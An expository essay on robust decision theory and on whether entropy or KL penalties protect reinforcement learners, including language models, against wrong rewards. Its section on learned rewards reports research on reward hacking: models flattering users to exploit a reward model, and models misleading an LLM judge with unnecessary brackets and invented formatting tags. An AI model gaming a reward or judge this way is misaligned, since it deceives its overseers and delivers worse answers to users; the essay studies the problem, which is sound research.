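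A multiplier agent distorts only the probabilities it has not been given. If a winning bet pays 1, a losing bet pays 0 and θ = 1, a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, while a bet on the unknown urn is worth −log((1 + e⁻¹)/2), or 0.380. The agent's worst-case probability of winning on the unknown urn is 27 per cent whether it considers betting on red or on black, and no single belief about the urn could produce both figures, because the probabilities of red and black must sum to one.

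This test needs the known urn. If every bet pays a definite prize in each state and the agent is told none of the probabilities, a multiplier agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with a more sharply curved utility function would. Simple lotteries with stated odds don't separate the two motives either, because they leave no model to doubt, so an observer needs both kinds of bet.

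With both, θ can be measured. Strzalecki's procedure starts with the sure amount a person would accept in place of a $100 bet on the known urn, which reveals the curvature of her utility. The corresponding amount for the unknown urn then reveals θ. If she would accept $50 for the first and $40 for the second, her utility is linear in money over this range and θ is about $122. Like β, θ has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of utility. The harder problem is that most real decisions, such as whether to hold shares, have no matching gamble with commonly known odds.

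### Why this penalty and not another?

The argument so far supports caution, but any penalty on alternative models would produce some caution. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterise a much broader class, in which the agent evaluates an action by

min over q of [Σ q(x) U(x) + c(q)]

The function U expresses the agent's attitude to risk, and c expresses its attitude to not knowing the probabilities. If c is infinite for every q except p0, the agent maximises expected utility under p0. If c is zero for a set of models and infinite for the rest, the agent judges each choice by the worst model in the set, as in an earlier theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Multiplier preferences are the case where c(q) is θ D(q‖p0).

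The central axiom of this class is a weakened form of Independence. Suppose an agent prefers a gamble with a half chance of action f and a half chance of a sure prize to the same gamble with action g in place of f. It must keep that preference if we replace the prize with another sure prize in both gambles. In effect, adding the same utility to every payoff never reverses a choice.

Strzalecki proves that one more axiom singles out the KL penalty. This is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if two actions have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's choice between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. The proof needs at least three separate events that matter to the agent, and goes roughly as follows:

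1. Together with the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that the agent maximises an average Σ p0(x) φ(U(x)) for some increasing function φ.
2. Adding a constant k to every payoff must not change any choice, so φ(u + k) has to equal a(k)φ(u) + b(k), where a and b depend only on k.
3. The only solutions that fit an agent averse to uncertainty are a straight line, which gives expected utility, and −exp(−u/θ).
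4. By the identity derived above, maximising the average of −exp(−U/θ) is the same as facing an opponent with a KL penalty.

Neither axiom refers to entropy or logarithms. The sure-thing principle excludes, for example, a penalty based on squared differences in probability. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for moderate payoffs, using this penalty amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose that three states are equally likely, and the value of an action is its mean minus its variance divided by 500. Action f pays 0 and 100 in the first two states, g pays 45 in both, and they pay the same amount in the third. If that amount is 0, g is better, by 29.1 to 28.9. If it is 100, f is better, by 62.2 to 62.0. This reversal cannot happen with the KL penalty, because the third state adds the same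 term to both sides of the comparison.

Whether a cautious agent should obey the sure-thing principle is debatable. In another of Ellsberg's problems, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If the states are the colours drawn, these choices violate the principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same when the ball is yellow. A multiplier agent cannot make both choices under that description. It can if the states are the possible mixes of balls, because red then has a known one-third chance of winning in every state, and "black or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance. Whether the theory can explain the choices therefore depends on which uncertainty the modeller treats as chance and which as ignorance.

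### Several models, all of them doubtful

People often have more than one model and suspect that none is right. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate these concerns. A "structured" model is one that the agent takes seriously, for instance because a scientific theory supports it. An "unstructured" model is any other distribution, with no theory behind it, and it serves only to test how badly an action could turn out. The agent's value is

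V = min over q of [Σ q(x) U(x) + θ × (the smallest divergence of q from any structured model)]

They call the unstructured models a protective belt around the structured ones.

Suppose an agent bets on red knowing that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are red. The structured models assume a fair draw from each possible urn. If the agent trusts this assumption but fears the worst mix, it values the bet at 0.40. If it also suspects that the draw might not be fair, the value falls to 0.29 with θ = 1. Telling the agent that exactly 50 balls are red would remove its concern about the mix but not about the draw, and the value would be 0.38.

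Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that within this family, an agent is neutral towards misspecification only if it takes the worst case over the structured models and ignores all others. They also show one limit on the agent's caution. If every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, the agent is at least as willing to bet on the first event as on the second, provided the penalty is a KL divergence or one of many similar measures.

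Some agents can also weight the models by how plausible they seem. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) uses entropy penalties for an agent that doubts both the weights and the models. Let λ be the penalty coefficient for distorting a model and ξ the coefficient for distorting the weights. Hashidate proves that the two penalties reduce to a single KL penalty if and only if λ equals ξ. The reference distribution is then the weighted average of the models, which a Bayesian would use for prediction. The proof relies on the chain rule, which states that the divergence between two joint distributions of model and state equals the divergence between their weights plus the average divergence between their state distributions given each model.

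Suppose the probability of red is 30 per cent in one model and 70 per cent in another, and the two models are equally plausible. With λ and ξ both 1, a bet on red is worth 0.380, the same as with a single model in which the probability is 50 per cent. Lowering ξ to 0.5 reduces the value to 0.363.

When the penalty parameters λ and ξ differ, the agent's overall caution varies from bet to bet. Hashidate's example is an investor with two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree on whether a boom or a crash is likelier otherwise. The value she places on a bet on a normal year depends only on λ, while her value for a bet on a boom also depends on ξ. Comparing such bets would reveal both parameters. Economists who replace the two penalties with one, as applied work regularly does, are therefore assuming that she doubts her models and her weights equally.

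### Caution that changes nothing

Distrusting a model need not change the decision. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) consider a researcher who uses a trial to estimate a treatment's average effect. Her model assumes that participants are a random sample of the population and that a coin toss decides who gets treated. In reality, the organisers may have recruited the friends of early participants, or steered people with worse prospects towards the treatment. She judges each estimation method by the highest value, over all distributions of the data, of its expected loss minus a KL penalty for the distribution's distance from her model.

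They prove that, for large samples and squared-error loss, maximum likelihood is still the best method, just as it would be if she trusted the model. Her distrust only makes her less confident in the estimate. The intuition is that the opponent makes large errors more likely in both directions, so shifting the estimate to guard against errors in one direction makes errors in the other worse.

The answer can change if she trusts part of the model. Andrews and colleagues introduce a "constrained multiplier" criterion, which requires the opponent to match certain averages that the researcher believes the model gets right. Maximum likelihood remains best if she trusts only the means of these sample averages, but if she also trusts higher moments, such as their variance, the best method adds a linear correction. Economists who doubt a model often estimate it from a few trusted averages and discard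 its other implications, which is wasteful unless their aversion to misspecification is extreme.

The analysis assumes that the quantity being estimated still has a meaning when the model is wrong. An average treatment effect usually does, but a parameter defined only within the model may have no true value to estimate.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

The axioms do not determine θ. Macroeconomists often choose it by asking how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the original. For a given θ, they compute the worst-case model and consider a likelihood-ratio test that decides which of the two generated the data. The detection-error probability is the average of the test's two error rates. At 50 per cent, the data cannot distinguish the models. If the probability is close to zero, the agent is worried about a model that the data would almost certainly have ruled out.

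In the example with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 and θ = 1, the detection-error probability is 11 per cent after ten observations and below 0.1 per cent after a hundred. An agent that kept θ at 1 would continue to guard against a model that its data had ruled out, so this method requires θ to rise as data accumulate.

QuantEcon's lecture notes *Doubts or Variability?* describe the best-known application. Shares have earned far more than safe assets, and Thomas Tallarini found in 2000 that a standard model of investors could explain this only with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, depending on how consumption is assumed to grow. Someone with a coefficient of 50 would give up almost 9 per cent of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that could raise or lower it by 10 per cent. Robert Lucas objected that no one had found coefficients that high in people's insurance or investment choices. Francisco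 Barillas, Hansen and Sargent replied in 2009 that the coefficient mostly measures investors' doubt about the model of consumption growth, since the same formula can describe either risk aversion or that doubt.

Their reinterpretation is plausible, but it needs more than a little doubt. Suppose consumption follows a random walk with growth of about 2 per cent a year. A coefficient of 50 corresponds to a fear that growth is really about 1.5 per cent. With 235 quarters of data, the notes' formula gives a detection-error probability of only about 3 per cent. At a more reasonable 10 per cent, the coefficient is 34, and doubt accounts for roughly two thirds of the extra return per unit of risk.

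The same θ can also represent very different degrees of doubt. A value of about 6 gives a detection-error probability of 10 per cent if consumption follows a random walk, but 40 per cent if it fluctuates around a fixed trend. QuantEcon therefore recommends holding the detection-error probability constant when comparing models, and letting θ vary.

The two interpretations predict the same prices but have different implications for policy. Investors who dislike well-understood fluctuations would gain a great deal from a smoother economy, whereas for investors who doubt their model, much of the gain would come from removing the doubt.

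An agent's behaviour may not reveal how much it distrusts its model. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) shows that even an observer who knew the agent's worst-case beliefs could not recover both its original model and its preferences. The worst-case beliefs of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 could come from a uniform model with θ = 1, or from a more pessimistic model, with probabilities of 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, and less distrust (θ = 2).

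### Errors the penalty cannot reach

The opponent can never give probability to a state that p0 rules out, however small θ is, because the KL penalty for doing so is infinite. Suppose the gamble could also pay −10, but the agent's model gives this outcome zero probability. The cautious value at θ = 1 is still 0.691, and it does not fall below 0 even as θ approaches 0.

If the model instead gives the disaster a probability of one in a thousand, the average payoff falls only from 1 to 0.989, but the cautious value falls to −3.11 and the worst-case probability of disaster is 98 per cent. The agent's caution therefore depends heavily on whether its model gives the disaster a tiny probability or none, and this is usually what the agent knows least about.

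Hansen and colleagues point out a similar restriction for quantities that vary continuously over time. If an investor models a share price as a trend plus continuous random movement, the penalty allows her to fear a different trend but not a different volatility. This is because they aim to consider only alternatives that are hard to detect, and a continuous record of the price would reveal the volatility exactly. The restriction is sensible if her model has survived a long test, but it gives her little protection in a situation her data never covered, where the most serious errors may be outcomes she left out.

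### When caution leads to randomising

The entropy penalty here applies to the world's behaviour, so it adds no bonus for the entropy of the agent's policy, but it can still make randomising worthwhile. In the unknown urn, a bet on either colour is worth 0.380 at θ = 1. If the agent chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin, and the draw does not depend on the coin, it wins half the time whatever the ball's colour. The bet is then worth 0.5, because the opponent can no longer lower its value by changing the proportions.

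Consider again the two lights, where the left one comes on 70 per cent of the time according to the agent's model. If the agent guesses left with probability w, its expected payoff is w when the left light comes on and 1 − w when the right one does. The best w is

w = ½ + (θ/2) log(0.7/0.3)

as long as this is below 1. With θ = 0.5 the agent guesses left 71 per cent of the time, and with θ = 1, 92 per cent. Once θ exceeds 1.18, it guesses left every time.

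An entropy bonus never has this last effect. Caution about the world makes the agent randomise only when different actions do badly in different states and its distrust is strong enough. If actions A, B and C give rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in every state, the agent has no reason to choose anything but A, however much it distrusts its model.

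## Does the entropy term protect against a wrong reward?

If options A, B and C are listed with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, an agent may still have a reason not to take A every time, because the list may be wrong. People make mistakes when they specify rewards, and a reward learned from human judgements is only an estimate. Defenders of the entropy term say that it hedges against such errors. A theorem supports them by showing that the objective with a KL penalty exactly equals the expected reward that remains after an imaginary opponent has made the most harmful changes to the rewards that certain limits allow.

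### An opponent who changes the rewards

In the theory of model distrust, the opponent changed the probabilities of outcomes. This opponent sees the policy q and then subtracts an amount Δr(x) from the reward of each option x. A negative Δr(x) raises the reward. The changes must satisfy

Σ p0(x) exp(βΔr(x)) ≤ 1

The opponent therefore can't lower every reward. With three options A, B and C, a uniform p0 and β = 1, an opponent that lowers A's reward by 0.5 and changes the rewards of B and C by equal amounts must raise both by at least 0.39.

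To find the worst case, let s(x) = p0(x) exp(βΔr(x)). These numbers are positive and add up to at most 1. Since Δr(x) is (1/β) log(s(x)/p0(x)), the agent's average loss is

Σ q(x) Δr(x) = D(q‖p0)/β − D(q‖s)/β

The opponent controls only the last term, which is smallest, at zero, when s equals q. The most harmful change is therefore

Δr(x) = (1/β) log(q(x)/p0(x))

and it leaves the agent with

Σ q(x) r(x) − D(q‖p0)/β

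This is the KL-penalised objective, so the policy that maximises it has the best guaranteed reward against this opponent. The opponent lowers the reward of any option that the agent chooses more often than p0 would, and raises the rewards of the others. The table shows the results for four policies.

| Policy over A, B, C | Expected reward if the list is right | Rewards after the worst change | Guaranteed reward |
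|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1.575 | 1.309, 1.309, 1.309 | 1.309 |
| A half, B and C a quarter each | 1.250 | 1.595, 1.288, 0.288 | 1.191 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.000 |
| Always A | 2.000 | 0.901 for A, no upper limit for B and C | 0.901 |

Against the Boltzmann policy, the opponent makes every option worth 1.309. The second row shows why the best policy must have this property. In that row, A is still worth more than B and C after the opponent's change, so the agent can improve its guarantee by moving some probability to A. The agent can always make an improvement like this unless all the options are worth the same. This is the indifference condition of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

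Once the rewards are all 1.309, every policy earns 1.309, including "always A". Randomising helps only because the opponent responds to the policy, just as someone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices. An ordinary mistake in a reward function doesn't change with the policy. But searching for the best option has an effect similar to an opponent's, because an agent that compares many options tends to settle on one whose reward is overestimated.

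### Correcting the set of errors

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee introduced this opponent in 2014, in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Their opponent faced a penalty that grew exponentially with the costs it imposed, rather than a fixed limit. They proved the indifference result for a single choice and used it to explain why a bounded agent's policy is random.

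Eysenbach and Levine (2019) extended the idea to tasks with several steps, using plain entropy instead of a reference distribution. They also tested it on ten problems with five options each. An agent that learned with an entropy bonus reached the best guaranteed reward. Fictitious play, an older method for solving games, matched this result only when it could also see the rewards of options it had not chosen. The test confirms the theorem, but because the opponent took its rewards from the set that the theorem defines, the test provides no evidence about the errors people actually make.

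*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) also covered changes in how the world responds to actions. Entropy protects against some of these too, but only if the designer trains the agent on a more pessimistic reward, roughly the logarithm of the intended reward plus a bonus for situations in which the next state is hard to predict. Eysenbach and Levine warned that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on, and that only fairly large entropy weights gave any robustness.

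Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, traced part of this pessimism to the missing reference distribution. With plain entropy, the opponent's limit is Σ exp(βΔr(x)) ≤ 1. If the opponent changes nothing, the sum for three options is 3, so the original reward isn't in the set the opponent can choose from. The worst case then only raises rewards. In the example, every option ends up worth 2.408, more than any reward on the list, and a guarantee against such increases is useless. The earlier analysis even implied that a larger entropy weight could make an agent less robust.

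If we put a uniform p0 back into the limit, all the worst-case rewards fall by (log 3)/β and the policy stays the same. The set now contains the original reward and some lower ones, and it grows as β falls. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises it for moving towards the water. When the penalty is weak, the opponent can change the rewards only a little, and the agent heads almost straight for the pill.

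### Which errors are covered

The theorem can be extended to any error, including one that breaks the opponent's limit. For a given error Δr, let

m = (1/β) log Σ p0(x) exp(βΔr(x))

Subtracting m from every Δr(x) brings the error within the limit, so the true expected reward is at least the value of the objective minus m. Changing m changes this guarantee but not the best policy.

Suppose the list is right about B and C, but A is worth 0 instead of 2. At β = 1, m is 1.141, which guarantees that the Boltzmann policy averages at least 0.168. It actually averages 0.245, while "always A" averages 0. This is some protection, though choosing uniformly would average 0.333. If A is worth −10, the Boltzmann policy still takes it two thirds of the time and averages −6.4.

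It is harder to justify preparing for this particular set of errors. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that every convex penalty on a policy corresponds to an opponent who changes the rewards, with the penalty determining which changes are allowed. So the existence of an opponent is no reason to prefer entropy to any other convex penalty. The set of errors comes from the formula rather than from a study of how rewards go wrong.

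Some of these penalties don't make the agent randomise. Under the squared-distance penalty from earlier, the agent always takes A. This agent also has an opponent, whose worst change to the rewards leaves A, B and C worth 1.667, 1.667 and 0.667. It is therefore also "reward robust", since it is guaranteed 1.667 against its own set of errors. Brekelmans and colleagues found that the best policy can also be deterministic under another family of penalties, even though the opponent still changes the rewards.

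We can also start from the errors and work out the policy:

- If each reward may be wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction, independently of the others, every policy loses 0.4 in the worst case. The agent should always take A.
- If the opponent may lower the rewards by a total of 2, divided as it likes, the best policy takes A and B half the time each and never takes C. Its guaranteed reward is 0.5, compared with 0.245 for the Boltzmann policy at β = 1.
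- If the agent has beliefs about how likely each error is and cares about the average result, it should take the option with the highest average reward under those beliefs. Randomising gains it nothing.

An engineer who knows what kind of reward error to expect can therefore usually do better than an entropy term. If the engineer knows nothing about the errors, they have no reason to prefer the set of errors that the entropy term protects against to any other set, and they still have to choose β, which determines the set's size.

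### Searching for an unknown goal

Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper contains another argument, which needs no opponent. Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and each illness has its own cure. A doctor prescribes one drug per visit until the patient recovers. If the doctor prescribes drug i with probability q(i) at every visit, a patient with illness i needs 1/q(i) visits on average. The expected number of visits is

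Σ p(i)/q(i)

where p(i) is the probability of illness i. At the minimum, a small transfer of probability between the drugs must gain nothing, so p(i)/q(i)² must be the same for both. The best policy is therefore proportional to the square root of the belief:

q(i) ∝ √p(i)

Here it prescribes the first drug 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, and the patient needs 1.6 visits on average. Always prescribing the first drug, which is more likely to work, makes the average infinite, because one patient in ten never recovers. Prescribing each drug as often as it is likely to work, 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time, takes 2 visits on average, the same as choosing by a fair coin toss.

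The square-root policy is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 if we define the reward of each drug as half the logarithm of p(i). Randomness is clearly useful here, and the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is about its goal. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that much of reinforcement learning has this structure, for example because a household robot has to guess what its user wants.

But the argument assumes that the doctor forgets which drugs have failed. A doctor who remembers will prescribe the drug more likely to work first and then the other, which takes 1.1 visits on average and needs no randomness. The square-root policy suits a searcher with no memory of earlier attempts, or a series of searchers who can't communicate. The entropy term also gives the right policy only because we chose the reward to produce it. If the reward were the probability of a cure, the Boltzmann policy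 at β = 1 would prescribe the first drug 69 per cent of the time.

### Blocked routes and moved goals

Experiments can test whether entropy helps against changes not derived from the formula. In an example from Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper, a robot arm learns to push a puck to a goal, and then an obstacle is placed in the way. The arm trained without entropy had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the arm trained with entropy used many routes and often got round it.

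*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) compares policy entropy, the kind discussed so far, with state entropy. Policy entropy measures how random the agent's action is in each situation, while state entropy measures how widely the agent's visits are spread over all the situations it could be in. An agent can have high policy entropy while staying close to a single route, but high state entropy tends to require several routes.

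They trained agents to cross an empty grid from one corner to the opposite one, then changed the grid in three ways. For each type of entropy, they used the largest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5 per cent. They tested every policy for 200 episodes and repeated the training with 25 random seeds. They also added a little policy entropy when training the state-entropy agents, to keep training stable.

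| Change to the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall blocks part of the grid | State entropy did much better than policy entropy or no entropy |
| Small obstacles scattered everywhere | Both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more |
| The goal moves to a random place | Policy entropy helped, and state entropy helped more |

In a puck-pushing task with a wall across the usual route, state entropy again did much better than policy entropy. This seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's example, but the results may differ because of the entropy weights. Eysenbach and Levine found that robustness needed a large weight, while Ashlag and colleagues ruled out any weight that noticeably harmed performance on the original task.

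Only the moved goal is an error in the reward, and it favours any agent that wanders, since the agent has to come across a goal it wasn't trained to reach. The result supports the idea that varied behaviour helps when the reward changes, but the standard entropy term was not the best way to get that variety. State entropy is hard to estimate from a few attempts, and it could do worse than policy entropy when the agents had only a few per estimate.

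Ashlag and colleagues also proved that no entropy term can exactly represent the worst case over a set of changes in how the world works. If every situation gives the same reward, such changes can't affect the total reward, but the entropy term still alters the objective. They also proved that entropy can harm an agent that cares about its average result in the worst few per cent of cases. For any entropy weight, there are tasks in which adding the term makes that average arbitrarily worse, because the term doesn't distinguish between safe and risky ways of varying behaviour.

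### Training on a wrong reward

The set of errors behind the entropy term has another flaw. Like the sets associated with KL penalties, it contains many reward changes that have no effect on what an agent should do. For example, if a designer gives an agent a bonus for entering a room and takes it back when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for any discounting of later rewards, every policy's total changes by the same amount. An opponent searching for the worst reward can waste much of its effort on such changes. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this.

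Their method groups together rewards that differ only in this way and replaces each group with one representative. The agent then trains on the representative of its own reward, with the usual entropy or KL term. They tested this on eight tasks, including simulated robots and two video games, with five random seeds. The average return rose by 17.6 per cent with an entropy term and by 39.0 per cent with a KL term. The largest gain came with a KL term on a simulated running robot, whose return rose from 1,583 to 3,288.

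Every agent in the main comparison had an entropy or KL term, so these figures don't show whether the term itself is useful. The tests with wrong rewards are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with random shifts in the reward that could reward walking backwards, then scored it by the original reward. The standard entropy-regularised agent's return fell from 2,862 with a correct reward to −260 with the largest reported shifts. The new method did better, at −188, but still failed. The running robot's return also dropped sharply, while losses on the other three tasks in this test were more moderate. The guarantee covers only errors of limited size, but the walking robot shows how little an entropy term may do when the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

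### Learned rewards for language models

The claim matters most for language models, because developers often train them on rewards they know to be imperfect. These rewards usually come from a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If training goes too far, the language model produces answers that score well but are bad, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. The usual defence is a KL penalty for departing from the original model, p0.

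The duality gives some reason to prefer this penalty to plain entropy. The opponent's limit allows the reward of an answer x to be too high by at most (1/β) log(1/p0(x)). At β = 1, that is 0.69 for an answer the original model gives half the time and 13.8 for one it gives once in a million. Reward models usually learn from comparisons of the original model's own answers, so they plausibly make their largest mistakes on answers that the original model rarely gives. Plain entropy allows the same error on every possible string of text, including gibberish.

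But the penalty gives little protection against reward errors on common answers. Suppose half of the original model's answers flatter the user, and the reward model wrongly scores flattery higher. A model that flatters in every answer has a divergence of only 0.69 nats from the original, so even a small difference in reward can outweigh the penalty when the penalty has a low weight.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then trained language models on the smaller ones. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the small reward model kept rising, while its true score rose at first and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score roughly followed

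d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Adding a KL penalty raised the small model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true score. Its effect was much like stopping the training early.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that whether the KL penalty protects against a wrong reward depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose that one answer in a million is overrated by 1,000 points and is actually no better than average. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1 point without improving true quality. Its divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats, so the penalty is tiny. If errors of 1,000 points were exponentially rare, with a probability of exp(−1000),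 the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 nat.

Kwa and his co-authors proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare more slowly than exponentially, a model can get an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small divergence without becoming any more useful. The guarantee from the duality also fails when the overestimate is heavy-tailed, because Σ p0(x) exp(βΔr(x)) is then infinite for every positive β, which makes m infinite. However, when Kwa and his co-authors examined existing reward models, the errors appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure may not be typical of current practice.

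The KL penalty has had mixed results in more recent experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with a gradient penalty. The gradient penalty discourages solutions where a small change in the model's parameters sharply changes the expected reward, on the theory that reward models are less accurate there. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat a reference answer for the first task, and the percentage of correct answers for school mathematics.

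| Task and source of the reward | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, another language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
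| Mathematics, fixed rules check the answer | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped whenever the reward came from a learned model or a judge. Its largest effect was on the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a judge, which could answer 37.5 per cent of the questions before training. Training without a penalty reduced this to 1.9 per cent, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5 per cent. In these experiments, unpenalised models learned to mislead the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags.

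When fixed rules checked the answers, there was much less reward error to guard against, and the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points while making almost no difference to the larger model's. We would expect this if the penalty acts as a hedge, because a hedge is useful only when the reward may be wrong. In line with this, Ackermann and colleagues note that several developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, although others keep it to make training more stable.

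The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every row, without keeping the model close to the original. So the KL penalty's success with learned rewards doesn't show that divergence from p0 is the right thing to penalise. The gradient penalty could still favour a solution where the reward is wrong but changes slowly, though Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments.

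Ackermann and colleagues also found that the way a model is trained can matter as much as the objective. In experiments on summarising text, they kept the KL penalty but regularly reset the reference distribution to the current model. For a model with one billion parameters, resetting raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62 to 78 per cent, and no single penalty weight did as well. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as with a single, weaker penalty. The duality compares only the final policies, so it can't explain this gain. They attribute it to longer training that settles in regions where the reward model is more accurate.

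*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty reduces the damage from a faulty reward by restricting how far the model can move, but the model still maximises that reward within those limits. The paper recommends correcting the reward itself to allow for likely errors. This requires some idea of what those errors are, which an entropy or KL term does not provide.

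## Can axioms of choice force the entropy term?

The defences so far justify the entropy term by something it does, such as guarding against a wrong reward. An axiomatic defence instead lists requirements that any reasonable chooser should meet and proves that only one formula meets them. The axioms in this section concern choices themselves, whereas Shore and Johnson's concerned beliefs and Ortega and Braun's concerned the resources used in deliberation.

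The best-known axioms of choice count against the entropy bonus, because under von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom a lottery is worth only the average utility of its prizes. If options A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the Boltzmann policy is worth 1.575 under Independence but 2.408 under the entropy-regularised objective. The difference is a bonus for the agent's own randomness. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) likewise says that the agent "is rewarded for randomizing".

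### Chance and choice

Pitis tries to remove the conflict by limiting Independence to lotteries over fixed plans, in which the agent has settled every action in advance and only the world is random. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the agent gets A or C, the toss is worth 1, the average of their values. Other axioms apply when the agent picks from a menu, so a menu can be worth more than the average value of what the agent picks.

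Pitis calls the difference an option premium. An agent that picks from the menu with the Boltzmann probabilities gets each outcome as often as one that must accept whatever a machine draws with the same probabilities. But the first agent could still change its mind, so Pitis thinks its position is at least as good. On this reading, the entropy bonus is the value of being able to choose.

Pitis imposes four requirements on choices from a menu:

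- Policy IIA. The ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their utilities, and not on what else is available.
- Policy monotonicity. A better option always has a higher probability than a worse one.
- Value IIA. An option's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Value monotonicity. Improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

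With three or more actions, these requirements hold if and only if, for some positive β, the policy is Boltzmann and the menu's value is expected utility plus H/β.

### The proof

The first step determines the policy. Let ψ(d) be the odds of an option against another that is worse by d. The odds of A against B are ψ(1), and so are the odds of B against C, so the odds of A against C must be ψ(1) × ψ(1). But A is better than C by 2, so those odds are also ψ(2). In general,

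ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which gives the Boltzmann policy. Pitis credits this step to Luce. The step needs three options, because with only two there is nothing to multiply, and any increasing function of the difference would work.

The second step determines the value of the menu. Let f(p) be the value lost by removing an option that the agent takes with probability p. A menu with one option is worth that option's utility. We can build the menu {A, B} by starting from either option, so

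U(A) + f(p(B)) = U(B) + f(p(A))

We can also add B and C to A in either order, which gives a second equation. The only function that satisfies both for all utilities is

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p)

In the example, A alone is worth 2. Adding B, which then has a probability of 26.9 per cent, raises the value by 0.3133. Adding C, with a probability of 9.0 per cent, raises it by 0.0943. The total is 2.4076, the same as expected utility plus entropy. If C is added before B, C adds 0.1269 and B adds 0.2807, and the total is unchanged.

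To prove that no other function works, Pitis defines h(p) as the difference between f and the formula. The axioms imply that h is continuous and that h(0) is zero. If h had a positive maximum at some probability p₀, the equations would force it to have the same value at p₀(1 − p₀), then at a smaller probability still, and so on towards zero. By continuity, h(0) would also have that positive value, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere.

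The third step extends the result to sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation gives the value of taking action a in state s as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is usually the value of the best action in the next state, but in the soft Bellman equation it is the value from the second step, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′,a′)). So the equation averages over chance outcomes, as Independence requires, and adds the premium only where the agent chooses.

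This can lead to odd decisions. Suppose an agent with β = 1 and no discounting can take a sure payoff of 2.2 or move on to the menu of A, B and C. It values the menu at 2.408, so it moves on 55 per cent of the time, although no option on the menu is worth more than 2 and its average payoff from the menu is 1.575.

### What the axioms assume

Always taking the best option satisfies Value IIA, apart from ties. As Pitis notes, Policy monotonicity excludes it. That axiom requires B to be more likely than C, but an agent that always takes A never takes either. Someone who doubts that the agent should ever take B has no reason to accept this requirement. The theorem therefore establishes how an agent that already spreads its choices should spread them, but not that an agent should spread its choices at all.

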